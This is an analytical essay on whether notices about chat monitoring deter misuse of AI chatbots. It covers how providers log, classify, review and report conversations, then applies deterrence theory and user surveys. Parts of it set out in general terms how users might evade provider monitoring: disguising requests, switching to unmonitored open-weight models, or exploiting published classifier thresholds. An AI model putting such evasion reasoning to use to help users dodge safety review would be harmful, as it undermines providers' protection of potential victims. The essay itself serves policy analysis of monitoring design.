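# Does telling users they are monitored deter misuse of AI systems?

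## What AI providers record, who reads it and what users are told

Companies that run AI chatbots record what people ask and what the models answer. They use software to search those records for crime and rule-breaking, pass some conversations to human reviewers, and sometimes close an account or call the police. They usually disclose this in a privacy policy or on a help page. A monitoring notice is any message that tells users about this recording, scanning or review, whether it is a sentence deep in a policy or a pop-up shown when a user makes a request.

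A monitoring notice might deter misuse, because someone who learns that a stranger may read the conversation could drop a harmful plan. The same person could also reword the request, open an account under another name, or run a downloaded model at home, where no company sees the conversation. The notice may also stop people who mean no harm from asking about their health or politics. Which of these effects is largest probably depends on the user and the kind of misuse.

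Misuse means using an AI system in a way that breaks the law or the rules of whoever runs the system, and very different people do it. The *Usage policies* of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbid academic dishonesty in the same list as fraud, scams and election interference, so a student who hands in a chatbot's essay is technically a violator. Fraudsters want money, and NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scams. Other users threaten or plan violence. Some are skilled and organised operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 the company banned a cluster of accounts that had promoted a fake think tank and tried to hide their Russian origin. Such operators presumably assumed from the start that someone might be watching.

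### One conversation, from storage to sanction

The process is easiest to follow for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of the steps. When a user sends a message, the provider's servers first store it with the model's reply and usually much other data. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law scholar Christakis (2026) lists uploaded files, voice recordings, IP addresses, rough location, time stamps and safety scores among the data that chatbot use generates.

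Software then examines the conversation, mainly using classifiers, which are programs that score messages for likely misuse and flag those above a threshold. OpenAI combines classifiers with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic uses specially trained versions of its chatbot Claude as classifiers during the conversation. According to Christakis, Anthropic also condenses individual exchanges into summaries of a whole account, which can reveal patterns across messages that look harmless individually.

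A false positive is a harmless message or user that a classifier wrongly flags. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its new classifier for finding child sexual abuse material in images that users upload would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If so, at least about half of the old tool's flags were false positives. A reviewer can often judge an image at a glance. Judging whether a violent paragraph is a plan or a short story is harder, so error rates for text could well be higher.

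At OpenAI, trained staff read each flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or escalate the case for deeper investigation. For child safety, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* specifies that human experts look only at what a classifier has already flagged. Most conversations never reach a human reader through that process.

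Human reviewers also read some chats for reasons unrelated to suspected misuse. Google sends a subset of chats with its Gemini assistant to reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, to judge the quality of the answers. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers this quality review and the search for rule violations in the same passage, so a user who is told that "humans may read your chats" can't tell which of the two the warning is about.

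The mildest response to misuse is a refusal, which the model gives immediately, without any human decision. A warning may follow, or the provider may end the chat. If reviewers find an offence serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

OpenAI refers users to the police when a conversation points to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, and it has loosened its reading of those words. In February 2026 its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government about an account whose owner had carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025, before the attack, but had not reported it because reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. The revised criteria do not require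 a user to have discussed target, means and timing, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the same account.

From July to September 2026, OpenAI sent law enforcement over 200 such referrals. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. Someone planning an attack would care about the share of such people whom OpenAI catches and reports, and OpenAI has not published anything from which an outsider could work that out. The number of referrals is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, but that comparison doesn't show how likely an attacker is to be reported. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including particular statistics.

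By contrast, reports to an outside body are routine for child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such cases.

AI providers also disclose user data when authorities request it. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving American authorities the content of conversations, and a subpoena or court order for other account data. It makes an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. Requests for content rose from 75 in the second half of 2025, of which 62 led OpenAI to disclose data, to 146 in the first half of 2026. Requests for other data rose from 224 to 620 over the same period.

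### How long the records last

Retention matters because a reviewer, or a detective with a warrant, can only read what still exists. Christakis compared the published policies, help pages and screens of five chatbots as they stood between 1 and 23 February 2026. His findings cover what the companies disclose, because he did not audit their internal practices. The table below combines his comparison with newer pages from Google, last updated in August 2026, and from Anthropic.

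| Provider | Ordinary and temporary chats | Flagged or human-reviewed chats | Stated reasons for human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Temporary chats: up to about 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period disclosed | Policy compliance, misuse, support, improving the system |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default; 72 hours for temporary chats or with saving switched off | Up to 3 years, even after the user deletes the chat | Quality of answers, safety, violations of terms |
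| Anthropic (Claude) | Gone within 30 days of deletion; up to 5 years for users who allow training | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | Abuse, security incidents, improvement depending on settings |
| xAI (Grok) | Private chats: about 30 days, longer for legal or safety reasons | No separate period disclosed | Improving the model, misuse, legal obligations |
| DeepSeek | No clear account of how its training opt-out works | No clear period disclosed | Security and operations |

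Meta, which runs the Meta AI assistant, was not among the five. Its terms, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, allow it to share information with law enforcement and others "if we believe it is reasonably necessary" to detect, prevent or address fraud and other illegal activity. That wording leaves far more to the company's judgement than OpenAI's test of imminent and credible harm, and users can learn much less from it about what would trigger a report. Google lists legally binding government requests and protection of the public among its grounds for processing Gemini data.

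Anthropic could keep a conversation that a classifier flagged in 2026 until 2028, and the classifier's score until 2033. Christakis notes that the score is only a number and that keeping it helps the company check whether a classifier's behaviour drifts over time. But this leaves a record that the conversation was flagged for up to five years after the conversation itself is deleted, which would make it hard for anyone to revisit a mistaken flag.

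Users can easily mistake a temporary chat for an unmonitored one. A temporary chat with Gemini disappears from the user's history, and Google does not train its models on it. But Google keeps the chat for 72 hours and may still use human reviewers to protect itself, its users and the public. Turning off activity saving also reduces how much Google keeps, but the same 72-hour retention and possible human review apply.

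### The forms a notice takes

Most monitoring notices are policy text. Anthropic's retention page is a typical example. It gives the two-year and seven-year periods for any chat "flagged by our automated trust and safety systems". This is precise and more informative than most notices, but users have to look for the page. The passage covers how long the company keeps data and does not mention what else may happen to the user.

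A standing notice appears closer to the product and is shown to all users, whatever they are typing. The best-known example is Google's, which currently begins "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis found that Gemini was the only one of the five chatbots with a warning this direct, and he treats it as the benchmark for the others. ChatGPT's disclosures were mainly in policies and help pages, with some variation between versions. Claude had only limited on-screen warnings by default, Grok had nothing like Google's notice, and he found no clear on-screen warning for DeepSeek.

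Two things weaken the example as a deterrent. Christakis calls it an interface warning, but his own comparison places it in the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, a help page separate from the box where people type. The sentence is also about confidentiality. In it, Google asks honest users not to enter confidential information and explains that it may use what they enter to improve its services. A person who wanted help with a fraud would learn that a human might read the request, but not that anyone was looking for fraud or what they would do about it.

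A third form responds to what the user has just done. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026), OpenAI announced messages that interrupt harmful behaviour in ChatGPT and direct people to help. When someone tries to find abusive material, the warning explains the consequences. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeat violations can bring longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Newsroom America lists among the advisers the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and a University of Kent researcher.

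Unlike Google's sentence, this warning tells users that the system has detected a particular request and what may happen if they make another. It also comes with a penalty, a 24-hour pause, so if attempts fall afterwards, it will be hard to tell whether the warning or the pause caused the drop.

Providers can also warn users outside the chat before banning them. In September 2024, OpenAI emailed people who had tried to get its o1 model to reveal its hidden reasoning and warned that they could lose access if they committed further violations. A ban also notifies the user, though later. OpenAI says most of its enforcement is between the company and the user and makes clear that the user has crossed a line.

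Users are rarely told that a reviewer has read their conversations. According to Christakis, they typically cannot find out whether reviewers have picked a particular conversation. OpenAI promises to notify users before it complies with a government demand for their data, unless the law forbids notice or the case is exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone. That promise does not cover reading by the company's own reviewers. A person whose chat was read and cleared will therefore probably never know about the review, and so will not be deterred by it.

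Christakis also asked all five chatbots, on 23 February 2026, how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a consumer chat would leak to other users. Every answer began by calling the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as private modes, deletion and placeholder names. Several also advised moving sensitive work to a model that runs offline on the user's own computer. Language models are unreliable sources on their makers' data practices, as Christakis acknowledges, and his question was about leaks, not misuse. But the answers do show what a user who asked this question would have been told.

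### Where monitoring is thin or absent

The largest gap in monitoring is open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run on their own machine. When they do, no provider sees or logs the conversation, no outsider reviews it, and there is no account to ban. DeepSeek, for example, runs a chatbot that stores conversations on its servers, but it also publishes the files of its main models. A user with adequate hardware can therefore run much the same model without being subject to DeepSeek's privacy policy.

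Enterprise AI products typically come with stronger contractual and technical protections than the consumer services Christakis studied in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. These protections do not always mean less monitoring. When a business user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30days, but flagged chats are subject to the same two-year period as consumers' flagged chats, according to its *How long do you store personal data*. In the version of Gemini that Google sells to organisations, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations and may keep them indefinitely. Employees who use it may face less scrutiny from Google and more from their employer.

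OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered some business customers "zero data retention", under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers once the model has replied. Automated checks can still run while a message is being processed, but later human review and the detection of patterns that only appear over weeks become difficult because little or nothing is stored. A notice telling these customers' users that people closely review their messages would therefore be mostly untrue.

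### What the law requires

European law comes closest to a general duty to tell users. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data must tell people what it will use the data for, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. A privacy policy can meet this requirement, and the regulation does not require a notice in the chat window. A warning does not excuse the company from its other duties. Christakis cites the task force that Europe's data protection authorities set up on ChatGPT, which concluded in 2024 that a provider may not shift its legal responsibility to users by declaring them responsible for what they type. On this reading, Google's warning is good practice, but Google must still lawfully handle whatever people enter despite the warning.

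Duties to report are narrower. American federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know of it, but not to search for it. This partly explains the gap between 700 reports a day and two police referrals. For threats of violence, long-standing federal law allows a provider to disclose the content of communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving death or serious injury requires it. OpenAI's policy on emergencies closely follows that language. The company has largely been free to set its own threshold for volunteering information, which is how it could change the threshold within months.

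The European Union's Digital Services Act is stricter on paper. It requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The Act was written with social networks and file hosts in mind, and it is less clear how far the duty applies to a private exchange between a person and a model.

Many measures that would make monitoring more visible to users are still only proposals. Christakis recommends a standard notice in the interface that humans may review chats and, where feasible, either a message telling the user when a conversation goes to a reviewer or a log showing who has had access. He presents these as conditions for lasting trust, not as a checklist for complying with European law. O'Leary's promises to Canada, including a direct contact for the police and more openness about referrals,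 were likewise company commitments rather than statutory duties.

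## How a monitoring notice could change what people do

A more visible notice, of the kind Christakis recommends, can reduce misuse only if some users read and understand it and then decide differently. The usual explanation for how it might change their decisions is deterrence, which means refraining from an act wholly or partly for fear of its consequences. Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham developed the theory in the eighteenth century with crime and the courts in mind. Most research since then concerns street crime, drug dealing and traffic offences, so applying it to chatbot users takes some guesswork.

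### Certainty, speed and severity

Theorists since Beccaria have described a punishment by its certainty (how likely it is to follow the act), its speed (how soon it follows) and its severity (how harsh it is). *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks certainty as the strongest influence on behaviour, then speed, then severity. *Deterrence* (Nagin) also ranks certainty well ahead of severity, but Nagin is less sure about speed. Researchers have had trouble measuring speed, and its effect is unclear even in theory, because people would rather pay a fine later but many would rather get a prison sentence over with.

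Nagin bases his case against severity on a few careful studies. Offenders in Florida face much harsher courts from the day they turn 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a comparable group, but the sentences probably cost far more than the crime they prevented. The threat of jail worked much better in a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, where the sentence would be short but was imminent and close to certain.

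Nagin concludes from the trial that a penalty need not be harsh, as long as it is unpleasant enough to matter. A chatbot's refusal is immediate and, for requests that the model recognises as harmful, very likely. But it isn't unpleasant enough to give anyone much reason to fear it, because the user loses only a few seconds.

The evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime comes mainly from policing. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed much less, presumably because police patrols had never done much to deter fraud. In a randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks officers deter mostly as "sentinels", whose presence puts people off before they act, and much less as "apprehension agents", who catch offenders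 afterwards. By that reasoning, a warning that appears while someone is typing a harmful request should deter more than a reviewer who reads the conversation later, unless the user is already thinking about the reviewer.

Nagin also narrows the old principle, claiming that the certainty of *apprehension* deters. Punishment depends on several uncertain steps: the police have to catch the offender, prosecutors have to bring a case, and a court has to convict and impose a sentence. Almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the first step. One reason may be that people can lose their friends, job or reputation after an arrest, whatever the court does later.

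Misuse of an AI system also leads to a penalty only after several steps. A classifier must flag the conversation, a reviewer must agree, and the provider must ban or report the user. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 50% and 20%, an act of misuse would have a 5% chance of being penalized. The informal consequences are probably milder than those of an arrest, because a ban usually stays private. A fraudster who loses an account keeps his reputation, although a student whose university sees the chat has more to lose.

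### Only perceived risk deters

None of these probabilities can deter people who don't know about them. Deterrence depends on perceived risk, which is the user's estimate of the chance that misuse will lead to a penalty. This estimate may be far from the real chance. *Deterrence: Some Theoretical Considerations* (Geerken and Gove, 1975) therefore defines a system of deterrence as a means of communication. It has to persuade potential offenders that the authorities will probably detect the act, that they will then probably catch and punish the person responsible, and that the punishment will outweigh the gain. Google's sentence about reviewers covers, at most, the first of these points.

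Perceived risk seems to be largely unrelated to real risk. *Arrested Development* reports that several studies looked for a relationship and found no evidence of one. Visible patrols may be an exception, since a would-be robber can see the officer. If perceived risk is also largely unrelated to real risk among AI users, a provider that doubled its review staff without telling anyone would deter few additional people.

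Telling users they are monitored won't necessarily deter misuse. The provider first has to change users' estimate of the risk, and even that may not be enough. Nagin describes a survey of young American men whose estimates of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, on average, when they became old enough for the adult courts. The study found no convincing change in the amount of crime they admitted to.

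### Carrying on more carefully

People who take a threat seriously may still not stop. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* (Guan and Lo, 2021) traces this idea to the sociologist Jack Gibbs. He distinguished absolute deterrence, in which a person avoids a type of crime altogether, from restrictive deterrence, in which someone who has already committed the crime cuts back to lower the risk of punishment. Jacobs, who studied drug dealers, later widened restrictive deterrence to include offenders who learn to avoid detection, whether or not they offend less. He called cutting back "probabilistic" and evasion "particularistic". Under this wider definition, people who are restrictively deterred still offend, but less often, more briefly or more carefully.

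Guan and Lo reviewed 34 studies of drug offenders and sorted the offenders' tactics by purpose. Some tactics, such as dealing at times and places with fewer police, make punishment less certain. Others, such as selling cannabis but not heroin, make it less severe. An AI user might likewise make fewer harmful requests, disguise them, or ask only for things that seem too minor to earn a ban. Fewer harmful requests would be a partial success for the provider. Better-disguised requests could be worse than no change, because the provider would no longer detect misuse that it might have caught before.

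The review is better evidence that these tactics exist than of how common they are. Of the 34 studies, 22 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and interviews with people who still sell drugs leave out anyone who quit because of the threat.

### Why the effect can wear off

A notice may also work at first and then lose its effect as users discover the real risk of being caught. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman made this argument about police crackdowns, which are short bursts of intense enforcement. *Using Crackdowns Constructively* explains that he sees them as a kind of bluff, in which the police seem to be everywhere for a while and potential offenders overestimate the risk. Most of the crackdowns he studied reduced crime at first, but in most of the longer ones the effect soon began to fade, sometimes while the extra police were still there. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*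 (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) reports that Sherman therefore recommended that police publicise a crackdown heavily and then withdraw in secret. He also warned that the bluff would stop working if police overused it. Later field evidence is mixed, but *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012) found that foot patrols in Philadelphia lost some of their effect in areas that officers walked for 22 weeks and not in those they walked for 12.

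A persistent user could learn the real risk quickly. Suppose someone reads a notice and thinks it equally likely that 10% or 1% of violations bring a penalty. After 30 violations without a penalty, this person should be about 95% sure that the lower figure is right, because such a run would happen 74% of the time at a 1% risk but only 4% of the time at a 10% risk. Users who were deterred by the notice commit no violations, so they learn nothing about the risk from experience. The deterrent effect therefore fades fastest among people who kept violating the rules, though they may tell others what they found.

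### Reminders and pauses

A notice could change behaviour by informing or interrupting users, as well as by frightening them. Some users break rules they have never read. OpenAI bans academic dishonesty in a usage policy that few students are likely to consult while writing an essay, and a message stating the rule might be enough for those who would rather comply. Other users act on impulse. Any interruption, even one that doesn't mention monitoring, gives someone typing in anger a few seconds to reconsider.

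A reminder of the rule should still work after users find out that the provider rarely punishes anyone, although they may stop reading it. It also gives them no new reason to disguise what they do. But neither a reminder nor a pause is likely to have much effect on a fraudster who knows the rule and planned the scam in advance.

An experiment could separate these effects from fear by giving some users only a delay, others only the rule, and others the rule plus a statement that the provider monitors the conversation. If misuse fell by the same amount in all three groups, the statement about monitoring would have had no additional effect.

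### A model with four options

Deterrence theory usually compares offending with not offending, but an AI user has at least two more options. One is hiding, or staying on the monitored service while disguising the misuse or their identity. Another is displacement, or moving the misuse to an unmonitored place, time or service. A small model can show when a notice leads to each response. An earlier model by Nagin, Solow and Lum describes how offenders choose among criminal opportunities with different risks of apprehension.

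Let b be the benefit that the user expects from the misuse, p the perceived risk and s the sanction, measured in the same units as b. The four options are then worth:

- misusing the service openly: b − p·s
- hiding: b − h − p′·s, where h is the effort of hiding and p′ is the lower perceived risk for someone who hides
- moving: q·b − m, where q is the quality of the substitute relative to the original service and m is the cost of moving
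- stopping: 0

The user picks whichever option is worth most. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works. The sanction s is 100 and the effort of hiding h is 4. A notice raises the perceived risk of open misuse from 0.01 to 0.10, and the perceived risk of hidden misuse from 0.005 to 0.02.

| User | Notice | Openly | Hide | Move | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious (b = 5, q = 0.6, m = 5) | Before | 4 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | Misuses openly |
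| Curious | After | −5 | −1 | −2 | 0 | Stops |
| Committed (b = 30, q = 0.6, m = 5) | Before | 29 | 25.5 | 13 | 0 | Misuses openly |
| Committed | After | 20 | 24 | 13 | 0 | Hides |
| Skilled (b = 30, q = 0.95, m = 1) | Before | 29 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 0 | Misuses openly |
| Skilled | After | 20 | 24 | 27.5 | 0 | Moves |

The number of users who misuse the system falls from three to two, but the provider can no longer see the misuse by the remaining two, where before it could see all three. A provider that counted only visible misuse would think the notice had stopped all of it.

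Hiding is better than open misuse whenever the effort of hiding, h, is less than (p − p′)·s, the expected penalty that hiding avoids. Here h is 4, and the notice raises the avoided penalty from 0.5 to 8, so hiding becomes the better option. The benefit b cancels out of the comparison, so this is true for every user, however much they want the result.

The benefit does affect whether a user stops. If nobody could hide or move, this notice would stop anyone with a benefit below 10. Being able to hide lowers that limit to 6. For people who can move as easily as the skilled user, the limit is about 1, so even a merely curious person would move to a substitute that good and that easy to switch to.

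Now suppose the notice also convinces people that disguise hardly helps, so that p′ rises to 0.08. Open misuse is still worth 20 to the committed user, but hiding is now worth only 18. This user therefore continues openly, which gives the provider a better chance of noticing. Raising both risks further would not make this person stop, because moving is still worth 13.

In the model, a reminder of the rule lowers b, since some people enjoy a result less if they know they broke a rule to get it. Because b is the same whether people misuse the system openly or hide it, a reminder can persuade people to stop without pushing anyone to hide.

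If the perceived risks later fall back to their old levels, the curious user starts misusing the system again, but the committed user may keep hiding. If h was mostly the effort of learning how to hide, the committed user has already made that effort, and hiding is now worth 29.5, compared with 29 for open misuse. A notice could therefore lose its deterrent effect and still result in more hidden misuse than before.

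The model treats misuse as a single yes-or-no choice, so it can't represent someone who cuts back from every day to once a week. It also gives a 1% chance of losing 1,000 the same weight as a 10% chance of losing 100. Durlauf and Nagin hold the expected loss constant in this way to compare certainty with severity. Given the weak evidence that long prison sentences deter crime, the likelier, smaller penalty probably deters more, so the model may overstate what a provider could gain by threatening harsher penalties.

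### How much to reveal

A provider that warns its users also has to decide how much to tell them. Tax authorities face a similar choice. *Ambiguous Enforcement* gives the example of the IRS, which decides whether to release information about the chances of an audit.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares announcing enforcement with keeping it secret. His subject is school exams, but he uses speeding as a metaphor. On a 100-mile road, for example, there might be enough police to watch ten miles, with a fine of 100 for each mile of speeding they see. If the police keep their positions secret, speeding on any mile carries a 10% risk of being caught and so an expected fine of 10, which would deter a driver for whom speeding is worth 5 a mile. Announcing the positions would be a mistake, because that driver could then speed on the other 90 miles without risking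 a fine.

A driver who gains 30 a mile from speeding ignores an expected fine of 10 a mile and speeds the whole way. If the police announce where they are, this driver at least slows down on the ten miles where a fine is certain. Secrecy therefore works better than announcement against people whom a small risk deters, and worse against people who respond only to a large one. For exams, Lazear concludes that teachers should tell students who find learning difficult exactly what the test will cover.

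Eeckhout and colleagues ask more generally how police should divide their attention if people know how closely they are being watched. In their opening example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would each commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two groups apart. If they check at random, everyone faces a 50% risk, which deters nobody, and there are 50 crimes. If they instead announce that they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else, and half of each group has brown eyes, 25 of the would-be offenders are deterred. Crime falls by half with the same number of checks, even though eye colour has nothing to do with crime.

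Whether police deter more crime by watching some people more than others depends on how crime responds as the risk of being caught rises. If extra risk deters almost no one until it reaches a level at which many people stop at once, the police should split the population into a heavily watched group and a lightly watched one. They almost never need more than two groups. If each increase in risk deters fewer people than the one before, they should watch everyone equally.

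Eeckhout and colleagues also criticise the scheme that Lazear analyses, because it leaves the unannounced part completely unwatched. Police usually do better if they keep some chance of catching people there. Similarly, a teacher could tell students that some topics are less likely to be on the exam, without ruling them out.

Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders did something similar between 2000 and 2003. They announced which stretch of highway they would monitor in which six-hour period, but hid the radar and did not say which direction it would cover. Eeckhout and colleagues calculated that an announcement raised the risk of a check from under 2% to between 20% and 24%. On the two major highways, speeding fell by between 5% and 19%, depending on the road and the statistical model. That is a modest drop, given that the risk of a check was more than 14 times as high. Some drivers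 presumably never heard the announcements, and some AI users would likewise miss a monitoring notice.

When the police announced radar checks on one road, speeding on other roads did not fall. This is only weak evidence against a general effect of reminding people about monitoring, because the announcement also suggested that the police would be busy on the announced road. They were slightly less likely to check the other roads on those days.

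In the Belgian case, radar was cheap to run, but the police could process only a limited number of tickets. AI providers face a similar limit, because their classifiers can check a huge number of messages but their human reviewers can read relatively few. Eeckhout and colleagues show that announced crackdowns are worthwhile in more situations under this kind of limit, because people who know they are being watched closely mostly behave and so generate few tickets. But radar seldom photographs an innocent driver, whereas a classifier's false positives would take up reviewers' time even if every user behaved.

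A crackdown works only if people can't easily leave the watched group, and this assumption fits AI use poorly. Nobody can change their eye colour, and a Belgian driver who avoided the highway had to use slower country roads. But an AI user might only have to wait a day or open another company's app.

Vagueness itself might deter people. Sherman and some other criminologists think police should leave drivers as unsure as possible about where and when checks will happen. *Ambiguous Enforcement* cites several works that note an aversion to uncertainty. It also cites one that found that young men involved in crime responded to enforcement much as standard economic theory predicts, and an experiment in which criminals took more risks than students or entrepreneurs. A vague notice could therefore unsettle a curious user but have little effect on a professional criminal.

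The Belgian police hid the radar so that drivers would not brake in front of it and then speed up again. For an AI provider, announcing that monitoring exists is like naming the stretch of road where the radar is. Revealing its thresholds, such as the score at which a classifier flags a message or the number of violations that leads to a ban, is like publishing the radar's position.

In the four-option model, publishing the thresholds could stop the notice from preventing any misuse. Suppose it makes hiding easier and safer, so that h falls from 4 to 1 and p′ from 0.02 to 0.005. Hiding is now worth 3.5 to the curious user, who had stopped, and 28.5 to the skilled user, who had moved elsewhere because that was worth 27.5. As a result, all three users now misuse the service in disguise.

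Lazear's argument supports more openness where detection is close to certain and disguise is difficult. A provider that can reliably recognise known abuse images has little to lose by saying that it reports every match, as long as it doesn't imply that it monitors nothing else. A fixed list of what a user must discuss before OpenAI calls the police would show a would-be attacker what to leave out. The looser criteria the company adopted after Tumbler Ridge are much less useful to someone trying to avoid a report.

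## Whether users notice the warning and believe it

In the invented figures for the four-option model, a notice raised the perceived risk of open misuse from 1% to 10%. A real notice can do that only if users see, understand and believe it. It also has to be news to them, since people who already expect a stranger to read their chats have little reason to change their estimate.

### What users already know

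Many users doubt that their chats are private but know little about who might read them. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users how far they agreed that such chats will stay private, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100. The average answer was 40, slightly below neutral, and answers varied widely. While 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Their doubts may have had nothing to do with monitoring, since someone who worries about hackers or advertisers can give the same answer as someone who expects a reviewer to look for fraud.

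DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 asked about monitoring more directly. Only 25% knew that courts or the police can subpoena AI chats, and 43% knew none of six facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats, including that human employees can review them. Even among self-described active AI users, a third knew none of the six. DuckDuckGo promotes its own service, Duck.ai, as the private alternative, so it benefits from publicising how little people know about its competitors' practices. It also reported the results unweighted. But some people who are told a fact and asked whether they knew it will say yes to avoid looking ignorant, so real awareness could be even lower.

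Other commercial surveys give different figures. In one published by KEYT, an American local news outlet, 50% of AI users did not know that a court could demand their ChatGPT conversations as evidence. That suggests about twice the awareness that DuckDuckGo found, although DuckDuckGo's sample included people who don't use AI. *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a survey by the marketing site Exploding Topics, found that 39.9% of users suspected that companies may save or review their chats. That figure combines storage with review, so it doesn't show how many users expect a person to read their chats.

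Academic surveys have found similar ignorance, but mostly about the use of chats to train models. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 54% did not know that companies could use what they typed to improve a model, and only 14% knew they could opt out. People unaware of training are probably also unaware of scanning for misuse, but Grosse and Ebert did not test this.

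Some users have beliefs that would make monitoring seem impossible. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes interviews with 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health. Seven thought that American health-privacy law protected these conversations, which in most cases it does not, and 17 had only vague notions of how companies might store or use what they disclosed. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), Malki and colleagues found that many users also misunderstood what happens when they delete data or opt out of training. Christakis found that on at least two chatbots, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button once overrides the training opt-out for the whole conversation, which users may not notice.

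Many of these people would learn something new from a monitoring notice, but they might not act on it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that participants who knew a lot about AI companies' data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful than the rest. These surveys and interviews also concern chatbot users in general, and professional fraudsters have more reason than most users to find out who is monitoring them.

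### Policy text and notices shown during use

Few people learn about monitoring from a privacy policy. The policies of leading chatbots take over 20 minutes to read (Cawley, *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*, 2026). In *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), Gumusel, Yan and Otenen asked 267 American chatbot users whether they review these policies or the terms of service, and whether they felt well informed about data handling before they started using a chatbot. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, the average answers were 2.38 and 2.30. The researchers recruited through social media and acquaintances, and nearly three quarters of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, so the general public may well read less.

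Figures on actual behavior are no more encouraging. *Ghost of the past* (2024) cites one study in which 26% of people joining a simulated social network viewed its policies, and another in which 20% of participants clicked to see privacy information. At those rates, about three quarters of users would not open a linked policy, let alone find the sentence about human review.

A notice that appears during use is much harder to miss. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested one with ten computer science students. The students used a copy of ChatGPT's interface for everyday tasks, such as summarising documents and drafting emails, and the material they worked with had personal details throughout. The researchers did not tell them the study was about privacy.

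In the first session, the students used the plain interface. In the second, one to four days later, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing names, addresses, social security numbers or similar details. The panel highlighted the details and offered to remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with fake ones. Students could also send the message unchanged.

The students concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy when they worked without the panel. When they had it, they thought more about privacy and did more to protect it, sometimes by editing messages themselves. But every student used the panel in the second session, after an hour's practice with similar tasks, so some of the change could have come from experience. Ten students are also too few to show how large the effect would be among ordinary users. Earlier research offers some support.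 *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) cites studies in which privacy notices worked better when they appeared at the moment of decision and fitted what the user was doing.

The panel warned about sensitive data and did not mention monitoring. If a monitoring notice got as much attention, someone planning misuse might, like the students, remove the revealing details and send the message anyway.

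### What people remember of a notice

The most useful figures on recall come from an experiment about persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card saying they were about to talk to an AI. A third saw the same card plus a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and the text of those instructions. Participants who saw a card had to stay on it for at least ten seconds, and a shorter version remained above and below the messages throughout the chat.

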